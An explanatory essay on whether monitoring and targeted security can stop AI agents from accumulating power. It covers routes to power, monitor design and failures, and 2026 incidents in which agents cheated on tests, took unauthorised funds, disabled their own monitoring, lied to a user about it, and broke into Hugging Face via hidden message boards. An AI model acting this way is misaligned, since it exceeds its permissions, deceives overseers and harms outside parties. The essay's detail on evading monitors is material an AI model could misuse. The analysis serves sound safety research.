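# Can Monitoring and Targeted Security Stop an Advanced AI from Gaining Power?

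## The idea of watching AI systems and guarding the routes to power

Surveillance and targeted security are two ways to keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system from gaining power its makers did not intend it to have. Surveillance means watching AI systems, the chips they run on, or the people who use them to notice dangerous activity. Targeted security means guarding a particular route to power, such as the software a hacker would attack, the companies that make DNA to order, or the procedure for authorising a weapon.

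Monitoring and targeted security both aim to prevent power accumulation, which means an AI system gaining resources, access or influence that nobody authorised it to have, or more than people could take back. The most serious form is loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". According to the report, some experts consider this outcome implausible, while others think it could go as far as human extinction.

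### Why an agent might gather resources

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a model run in a loop. A person states a goal, the model writes a plan, and a surrounding program carries out each step with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The program then returns the results to the model, which picks the next step. *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, a cybersecurity practitioner's catalogue of what a rogue agent might try, similarly defines agents as models that can run a loop until they reach a goal.

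The classic argument for expecting AI systems to accumulate power is that money, computing time and information help with almost any task, and that an agent can't complete its task if someone switches it off. This argument applies even if nobody built a desire for power into the system. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made it in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Philosophers call it instrumental convergence because very different goals converge on the same means.

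Researchers disagree about how much the argument predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises it using decision theory. He models an agent facing a tree of choices and chance events that lead to possible outcomes. He represents the agent's final goals as a list of numbers, one for the value of each outcome, and treats the list as random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Power is a convergent goal if, under most such lists, the agent does better by choosing the option that gives it more power. He concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal contains "at least an element of truth", but he also proves that no such notion of power can rank every set of options. For example, an agent offered either a large sum of money or the passwords to a laboratory might choose either, depending on its goals. The prediction is more definite for an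 agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that neither the leading informal defence of instrumental convergence nor the mathematical theorems about it establish a claim strong enough to support fears of human disempowerment. Tarsney agrees that the theorems are narrow, since they assume particular kinds of goals and environments.

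However that dispute ends, a lock on a server or a bank account is useful if some agents sometimes take things that nobody gave them, and ordinary training can lead them to do so. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a system act, scores the result, and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score only approximates what the developer wants. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game whose real goal, Ascension, is reached so rarely that rewarding it alone teaches a system nothing. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. Agents with access to real computers can pursue a score through actions that have effects outside the test. In 2026, models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking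 skill, and Fortune (2026) reported that they did so to cheat on the test.

A stranger case comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent called ROME, says the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. During reinforcement learning, the agent had diverted chips to mine cryptocurrency. It had also connected to an outside address in a way that can let outsiders through a firewall. Neither action was requested in a prompt or needed for the assigned tasks.

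Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reported that on 26 June 2026 an OpenAI research model used tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. The model was working on a cryptocurrency trading app and failed to get free tokens for testing it. It then paid the test fees from the funded wallet. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value.

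The amounts taken were small in both cases, and neither case shows an agent trying to build a lasting position. The wallet case fits the instrumental argument well, since the fees were an obstacle to the model's task. The mining did nothing for the task, so it fits the argument badly, but it does show that training can produce resource-taking that the developers neither asked for nor predicted.

### The routes

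A route is any way by which an AI system could gain power. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, pointed out that the routes are alternatives. Any one of them might be enough, so blocking one leaves the others open. The main ones are these:

- Stealing its own model files. A model is in essence a very large file of numbers, its weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. An agent that copied its weights to an outside server could leave a version running that its developer had no means of switching off. Encrypting the file and capping the rate at which data can leave the network both make this harder.
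- Hacking. Software flaws and carelessly stored passwords give access to other organisations' data and machines.
- Buying or stealing computing time. An agent could rent servers or take over badly secured ones, and it would need them to run copies of itself.
- Earning or stealing money, through ordinary work, email fraud or the theft of cryptocurrency.
- Obtaining weapons, by buying them, making them, or taking over those that armed forces already own.
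- Persuading people. A person can pass the identity check that stops a program, or switch off an alarm. Some helpers might do it for pay and others because the agent had deceived them.
- Receiving authority. People may simply put an AI system in charge of things.

Money is especially important to guard because an AI could use it to gain access to other routes to power. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) lists what an agent could buy with cryptocurrency: servers to run copies of itself, disinformation services, weapons from illegal online markets, and computing time to train more AI systems.

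Authority is probably the hardest route to guard, because each step towards it looks legitimate and so would not set off an intruder alarm. Sotala describes firms that hand decisions to software because their competitors will outdo them otherwise. He cites automated trading, which firms trust with enormous sums even though a software fault cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. He also describes people who keep the formal power to decide but approve whatever the system recommends, because this protects them from blame.

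Several of the other routes overlap, which helps a defender. Renting servers, hijacking them and running stolen model files all depend on chips in somebody's data centre. A chokepoint is something like this that many routes must pass through and that people can watch or guard. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five things that an out-of-control AI system would need to function at global scale: data centres, networks, electrical power, production facilities and robots.

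### How the approach differs from alignment and confinement

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith distinguishes alignment, the effort to give an AI system good aims, from controlling the system's options. Surveillance and targeted security are ways of controlling options. They are meant to make a grab for power fail without changing the system's aims. Carlsmith compares the two kinds of protection to a prison's guards, who notice and respond to trouble, and its bars, which stay in place.

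Confinement, or "boxing", also restricts a system's options, but only by keeping it in a sealed environment. Sotala gives several reasons why this may not be enough, even if the system can't escape on its own. A company might release its system to keep up with competitors. A designer might come to think confinement is wrong, or believe, rightly or not, that the system is safe. Someone who is dying or losing a war might risk releasing it. Confining one group's system also doesn't prevent another group from releasing its own.

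Guarding the outside world covers more of these cases. A patched server resists an attack equally well no matter who built the attacking model, and whether a criminal directs the model or it acts on its own. Bengio and colleagues list as one possible cause of lost control that someone designs or instructs a system to undermine it, and good alignment work at a careful company would not stop such a person. That work also would not reach every open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. Monitoring inside an AI company can look for rogue deployments, which are sets of agents running there without human knowledge or permission, but it does not cover downloaded copies. In August 2026, after its agents had worked around technical controls, OpenAI warned that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable.

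Gruetzemacher claims that making the world harder to seize would also deter AI systems, because a system assessing a takeover would face more uncertainty. Carlsmith likewise thinks that imperfect barriers can change an AI's incentives. This seems right for a system that weighs its chances, but deterrence offers less protection against an agent that takes resources as a by-product of training, as ROME did.

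### Five tests

Any measure of this kind faces five tests: coverage, chance of detection, time to respond, cost, and robustness as the capability gap grows.

Coverage is the share of systems, actions or routes that a measure reaches. In Carlsmith's example, overseers check one AI action in a thousand, and an escape takes five actions. The chance that they check none of the five is 0.999⁵, or 0.995, so a sampling rate that may seem adequate for quality control is close to useless against a plan this short.

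The chance of detection is how likely a check is to reveal a problem. A monitor is a person or program that checks an AI system's actions or written reasoning (the text a model produces while working towards an answer) for trouble. It can miss a bad action in the material it checks, and people can misread a correct alert. *Let It Flow* reports that the Alibaba team first took the firewall's warnings for a configuration error or an outside break-in. They found the real cause only after matching the times of the alerts against the training logs.

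Time to respond is the time between a dangerous act and an effective countermeasure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported two incidents that OpenAI rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months later. Even one night can be too long if, as Carlsmith describes, an agent takes its harmful actions in a short burst and the alert waits until the next morning for a human reviewer.

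Watching AI systems and guarding the routes to power takes money and computing power. It can also reduce privacy and slow work, and Bengio and colleagues note that keeping AI systems out of critical settings may reduce their benefits along with the risk. These burdens limit how much companies check, since a company that inspects every output in depth may fall behind one that does not. Carlsmith expects that enough computing power would do much to make automated review fast and comprehensive, and he regards scarce or slow review as a less fundamental obstacle than the problem of robustness.

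The capability gap is the difference in ability between an AI system and those who monitor or defend against it. As the gap grows, the system may find strategies that people could not have devised or could not recognise in progress. Carlsmith treats this as the core difficulty. A capable system might also interfere with the safeguards by underperforming when evaluators measure its skills, or by approving another AI's bad actions when it serves as the monitor. A superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks, might use routes to power that nobody had listed. A measure could do well on coverage, detection, speed and cost against current agents and still fail when the capability gap is large.

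### Many steps against many routes

Suppose a plan takes ten steps, and a monitor independently detects each step with probability 0.2. The chance that it misses all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it detects at least one step about 89% of the time.

Suppose an agent has ten separate routes to power, and the defences on each hold independently with probability 0.95. All ten hold with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which leaves a 40 percent chance that at least one fails. A plan with many steps helps the defender, who needs to notice only one of them, but having many routes to choose from helps the agent because only one has to be open.

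Real attempts combine multi-step plans with a choice of routes, so much depends on how people respond to an alarm. Suppose there are ten routes, each requiring a ten-step plan under the same weak monitor. If people shut the agent down everywhere after the first alarm, it gets one attempt, with a success rate of about 0.11. If they close only the route where it was caught, the agent can try the next one, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts goes undetected is about 0.68.

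All of these figures assume that the result at one step or route is independent of the result at any other. An adversary that plans can break that assumption. The monitor's rate of 0.2 might come from recognising every step of one kind of plan in five and missing the other four kinds entirely. A plan picked at random would then stay unseen with probability 0.8, and an agent that had learned which kinds the monitor misses could stay unseen every time. An adversary can also learn from failed attempts on the routes. If each failure lowers the next route's chance of holding by one percentage point, from 0.95 on the first route to 0.86 on the tenth, the chance that all ten hold drops from 0.60 to about 0.37.

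Adding more safeguards does not solve this by itself. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways they can fail, and notes that extra layers add no protection if every layer fails under the same conditions. The same applies to guards and monitors. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in similarly calls for security controls that are independent of one another across prevention, detection and mitigation. A firewall, a spending limit and an automated reviewer would not meet that standard if they all depended on the same administrator's password.

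## Monitoring AI agents inside the companies that build them

AI companies use their newest models as agents in their own research before selling them. Such an agent often has the same permissions as the engineer it works for, including permission to start jobs in the company's data centres, so a rogue deployment could begin there without a break-in. Monitoring should also be easier inside the company than elsewhere, because the company controls both the model and the machines and can record everything the agent writes and does.

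### How a monitor works

Companies still rely on ordinary security tools such as network logs. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), note that it is now also common to use a language model as the monitor. A typical system has four steps:

1. The program that runs the agent saves a transcript of the session. The transcript contains the person's request, the model's written reasoning, each command the model issued and the result of each command.
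2. The monitor reads the transcript along with a description of what to look for. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), this can include mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. The monitor then scores how suspicious the session looks.
3. Software compares the score with a threshold and drops every session that falls below it. Further filters may discard some of the sessions that the monitor flagged.
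4. A human reviewer reads what remains, judges whether the agent did something wrong and decides what to do about it.

Much of the monitoring inside AI companies happens offline, meaning the monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a faster system for customers who buy access to its agents. This monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions while it works and can stop the conversation. OpenAI warns that a harmful action may already be complete by then, and that stopping the agent does not undo it. Depending on how a customer connects to the model, OpenAI may be able to stop a session or only send an alert. The system does not cover requests through the Chat Completions interface, although other safety checks still apply to them.

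Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors by writing synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of an agent misbehaving, and counting how many the monitor flags. As of early 2026, outsiders could not judge the whole process from the published results. Anthropic gave the share of synthetic attacks that its monitor flagged, but not the share that passed the later filters and reached a human reviewer. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

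### False alarms

Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and one of them is dangerous. Its monitor catches 80% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it produces 0.8 true alarms (1 × 0.8) and about 1,000 false ones (999,999 × 0.001), so only about one alarm in 1,250 is real.

This monitor correctly passes 99.9% of harmless sessions, but dangerous sessions are so rare that false alarms still far outnumber true ones. Overlooking this effect is known as base-rate neglect. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 21 people checking alarms for eight hours a day. Each of them would see a real case about once in 26 working days, after dismissing more than a thousand false alarms, and could easily dismiss the real one too.

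A second check can reduce the number of false alarms that reviewers see. If it passes 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, reviewers get about 20 false alarms a day, and roughly one alarm in 29 is real. But the second check also lowers the catch rate from 80% to 72% and uses more computing power. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said it would use significantly more computing power to monitor written reasoning. The Next Web later reported that OpenAI accepted a 20% computing overhead for its new safety monitoring.

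### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The broadest outside review of these systems is *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. It covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving.

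METR asked whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. Means refers to the harmful actions an agent is capable of, motive to whether it might attempt them, and opportunity to whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The same agents were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by a charity that gives career advice, describes one test of this weakness. A METR researcher wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

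On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or appear to finish, the work. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one difficult programming task. In another case, the same model had instructions to use a particular AI service, but the account was out of credit, so it found a free service online and used that. Limits on computing can therefore give an agent a reason to look for more. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

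The base-rate example is also more complicated if agents cheat often. Many alarms will then be correct, and the reviewer has to find one dangerous session among thousands of cases of ordinary corner-cutting. A reviewer who has seen an agent fake a test result a hundred times may not look closely at the next case.

The evidence on opportunity was mixed. METR found that the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Some of this evidence comes from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model. He got past the existing monitors with modest effort. 80,000 Hours reports that he found cloud jobs that the agent monitoring did not cover and agents with broad permissions. Anthropic fixed one of the flaws within a day, but Rein suspected that roughly 5 to 20 basic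 ones remained.

Rein, who had tested the system, still expected Anthropic to catch a misaligned agent within days, or weeks at most. He thought that any single bad action had a good chance of going unnoticed, but that an agent would need many actions to achieve anything serious, which would give defenders more chances to catch it. Some safeguards also did not depend on a monitor. At Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, two people had to approve access to model weights.

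METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. I think the most important condition here is that someone is actively investigating.

The finding assumes that someone at the company already suspects a problem and investigates. METR also expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months.

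The companies took part voluntarily, which limited what METR could publish. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and left. Companies could remove or anonymise private details, and METR disclosed a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says that its dependence on good relations with the companies made it slower to contest removals, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies. But unlike in some earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions. The report is therefore better evidence about the industry as a whole than about which company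 has the weakest monitoring.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In the meantime, it did a narrower study after the July intrusion, covering one incident at one company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes this work, which took six days at OpenAI's offices.

### Why monitors read the reasoning

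METR thought monitoring was likely to work largely because AI agents write out their reasoning. A standard language model does a fixed amount of internal computation for each word it produces, so to solve a problem with many dependent steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. METR concluded that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of such steps without writing, so an agent with a complicated plan would have to write much of it down.

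The reasoning can also reveal intent. It often shows whether a command that deletes a file is routine tidying or an attempt to destroy evidence. In tests on coding agents, a monitor that read the reasoning was much better at detecting cheating than one that saw only actions and outputs. In Rein's exercise, he could plan in private, unlike a model, and METR judged that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been reading his notes.

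### How readable reasoning can be lost

Training can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. In October 2026, Google described a training run that penalised reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The penalty had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

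The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

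Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought it was cheating less, when it was probably cheating more. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so its reasoning had become less reliable but was still useful.

OpenAI made a similar mistake, accidentally grading the reasoning of several models during training, but this seems to have done less damage. Its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects that enough training pressure on a model's reasoning would make that reasoning less useful to monitors.

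Penalties can cause problems even if they apply only to actions. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses reward if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the agent earns an average of 10 points by breaking a rule and 4 by following it, but loses 10 points if caught. If the monitor catches a violation with probability *p*, breaking the rule earns 10 − 10*p* on average, which is more than 4 whenever *p* is below 0.6. The agent therefore earns more by following the rule if the monitor catches 80% of violations, but more by breaking it if the monitor catches 50%.

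The catch rate can also change during training, because an agent that gets better at its task may also get better at avoiding the monitor. Baum argues that more training can then make a system less safe, and that improving the monitor helps but does not remove the underlying incentive. The argument is based on an analysis of incentives rather than an experiment, so it does not show how often this happens in real training runs. Still, it gives companies a reason to be careful about using the same monitor to train an agent and to guard against it.

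Newer models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to AISI figures cited by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes.

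Model designs may also be changing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch article saying that Astra would use a technique called recurrent depth. Models that use this technique generally run some of their internal layers repeatedly before producing a word, so they can do more of their reasoning where a monitor cannot read it. METR's conclusion about the models of early 2026 may therefore not hold for Astra.

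AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested whether models could do this when told to, and gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use. This ability can also go unnoticed for some time. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had strong control over its written reasoning, but the test that revealed this did not exist when Google released the model.

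If monitors can no longer rely on reasoning, they have to judge agents by their actions. AISI tested this kind of monitoring by asking models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are sealed environments that restrict what a program can reach. It used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, 凤凰网科技 reports, the model escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of sessions, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its sessions. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

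### When agents weaken the monitoring

Monitoring also fails if an agent can turn it off. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases of agents doing this during routine coding work. On 3 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent disabled automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to do so. In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent removed the monitoring from a program it was moving and then told the user that it had not.

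The agents ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in the first case the monitor kept recording its findings, but no human received an alert. A monitor's catch rate matters little if its alerts don't reach someone who can act on them. OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that brings in the security team immediately, and no automatic system stopped either agent.

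OpenAI's monitoring also had a wider gap. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Zorz explains that the original agent was still monitored, but the work it had launched was not. Rein had found a similar weakness at Anthropic months earlier. This weakness matters particularly for rogue deployments, which need somewhere to run unmonitored.

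ABC News reports that OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for the agents' behavior, but thinks it could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pushed too hard to finish their work. The right fix depends on the cause. Clearer instructions might be enough for an agent that misunderstood why monitoring mattered, but an agent with a tendency to avoid monitoring could look for another way around it. According to Zorz, OpenAI plans to restart agents from the same point in a task to see how they continue, and to examine the models' internal activity.

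OpenAI has also specifically instructed the automated reviewer that checks its internal coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring. Zorz notes that the reviewer was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures. A more promising plan is to require a safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work that runs on OpenAI's systems, and to automatically shut down any work that doesn't meet this requirement. This could stop an unmonitored job even if no reviewer had noticed the agent launching it, as long as OpenAI has a complete list of what is running.

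## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

By spring 2026, OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and many of its largest training runs, but not of the agents taking its hacking tests. Between May and July, agents in training runs and in those tests exchanged messages without permission, reached the internet from machines that OpenAI had meant to keep offline, and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI staff saw parts of this as it happened.

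The agents worked in sandboxes. Many tasks needed extra software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes fetch it from an internal package server running Artifactory. Unlike the agents, the server could download from the internet. Many agents also shared one login to the server, so each could see files the others left there.

OpenAI's technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give this sequence:

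- 12 May: An agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload the file.
- 26 May: Agents got onto the internet by making the server send requests for them. Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission.
- 26 June: Agents in a hacking test gained administrator control of the server.
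- 27 June: A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff investigated, and the test continued.
- 5 July: OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' heavy use had crashed the server. It took the server offline and rebuilt it.
- 8 July: A day after the hacking tests resumed, agents reached the internet again and started a second message board.
- 10 July: An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break in.
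- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.
- 19 July: A security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual use of the package server's credentials.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected its own agents with the break-in.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed its role.

The first message came 68 days before the alert that uncovered the activity.

### The warnings

A team noticed the message board in late May, about 46 days before agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the board or understand the significance of the messages. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. In late August it was still reviewing how staff had handled the early signals.

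The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the staff who investigated it were largely right about the cause. They traced the scanning to a hacking test whose agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The on-call staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things.

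On 5 July, responders found an administrator account that the agents had created and add-on programs that let the agents run commands on the server. The responders removed the shared login, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Rebuilding the server also incidentally wiped the message board. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached a public website through the rebuilt server. By that afternoon they had a new board, with messages written as folder names.

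OpenAI had closed one route, but the agents could still try others. The research model behind most of the later activity had also been in training while the first board and the internet connection were available. OpenAI's reviews found that the model's training had rewarded similar behaviour, and rebuilding a server could not undo the effects of that training.

The response on 19 July was slow too. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took full control of a machine in the research cluster and created another administrator account.

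Most of what the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to analyse the incident, but their review covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the break-in but not the sighting in May, the June alert or the 5 July response. OpenAI's account is still unflattering, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from it that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

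OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested its monitors on an incident it had already studied, and it had tuned them for the investigation to catch this kind of behaviour, so the result may be too favourable. A day's notice is also less than the two weeks the June alert provided. Better monitoring would have helped only if the people it paged had decided to stop the test.

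### What drove the agents

The agents were trying to cheat on a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a security flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one: (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700).

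OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and find the board. Agents rarely gave up, and some inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts many AI datasets, might hold the answers.

Most of them already had the flag, which OpenAI says they had worked out from the test's public code. They had also read that the grader would check whether they had used the intended flaw to get it, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include that check, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

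Training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that complex cheating like this and probing of the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents sometimes tried to hide cheating from the automatic grader by tampering with their message logs. They described this explicitly in their reasoning. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its graders and monitors read.

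The message board changed what individual agents did. Some looked for flaws, while others looked for credentials or coordinated the work. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information that might be useful to the group. This fits the instrumental argument for power accumulation better than the cryptocurrency cases did, because the agents collected general-purpose resources before they had a specific use for them.

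Agents also adopted goals from one another. One paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission to proceed. Others declined to take part after reading the board, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. A monitor that reads each session separately could miss some of this, because an instruction that looks legitimate in one transcript may have come from an agent with no authority to give it.

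### What the agents gained

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They went from running code on a single server to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

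Inside OpenAI, the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

Some of this access outlasted the agents that obtained it. On 13 July, agents stole a key that could be used to forge administrator credentials for the package server. Six days later, agents running on a different model found files left on the server that contained the key and the code for using it, and made themselves administrators again. A defender who stops the agents must therefore also find what they left behind and replace every key they could have copied.

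The agents had far more access than anyone had given them, which meets the definition of power accumulation. They used it mainly to look for test answers, and OpenAI's account shows no sign that they planned to keep it for later use. An agent with such a plan would have had 68 days from the first message, although it would probably have needed to attract less attention than these agents, which crashed a server.

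### What Hugging Face caught

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.

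When OpenAI called again on 20 July about Hugging Face credentials it had found in its investigation, Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside storage account that the agents had used. Each company had part of the evidence, and they established the connection by comparing what they had.

Hugging Face's access restrictions also had some effect. One agent obtained a server's temporary credentials but could not use them to list the rest of the cluster or read its stored secrets. Another proposed a change to private source code, but it never reached a released product. But other agents found ways around the restrictions, and the main activity ended three days before Hugging Face's announcement. Investigators later recovered about 17,600 agent actions from a campaign of roughly four and a half days, or about 160 an hour,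 a rate that a human team reviewing alerts one at a time would struggle to match.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI's own alert. It had an advantage because it could see damage to its own systems without having to judge whether an agent was doing its assigned work. However, this kind of detection depends on the victim's ability to investigate. Hugging Face is a technology company that keeps detailed logs, and many organisations an agent might attack are much less capable of investigating.

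### Other delays

A model's action can go undiscovered for weeks if the victim does not notice it, as an Anthropic incident shows. In a test, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented eyewitness tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification email went to the police department's spam folder, and that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later.

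Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October, along with cases of its models exploiting flaws on outside servers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

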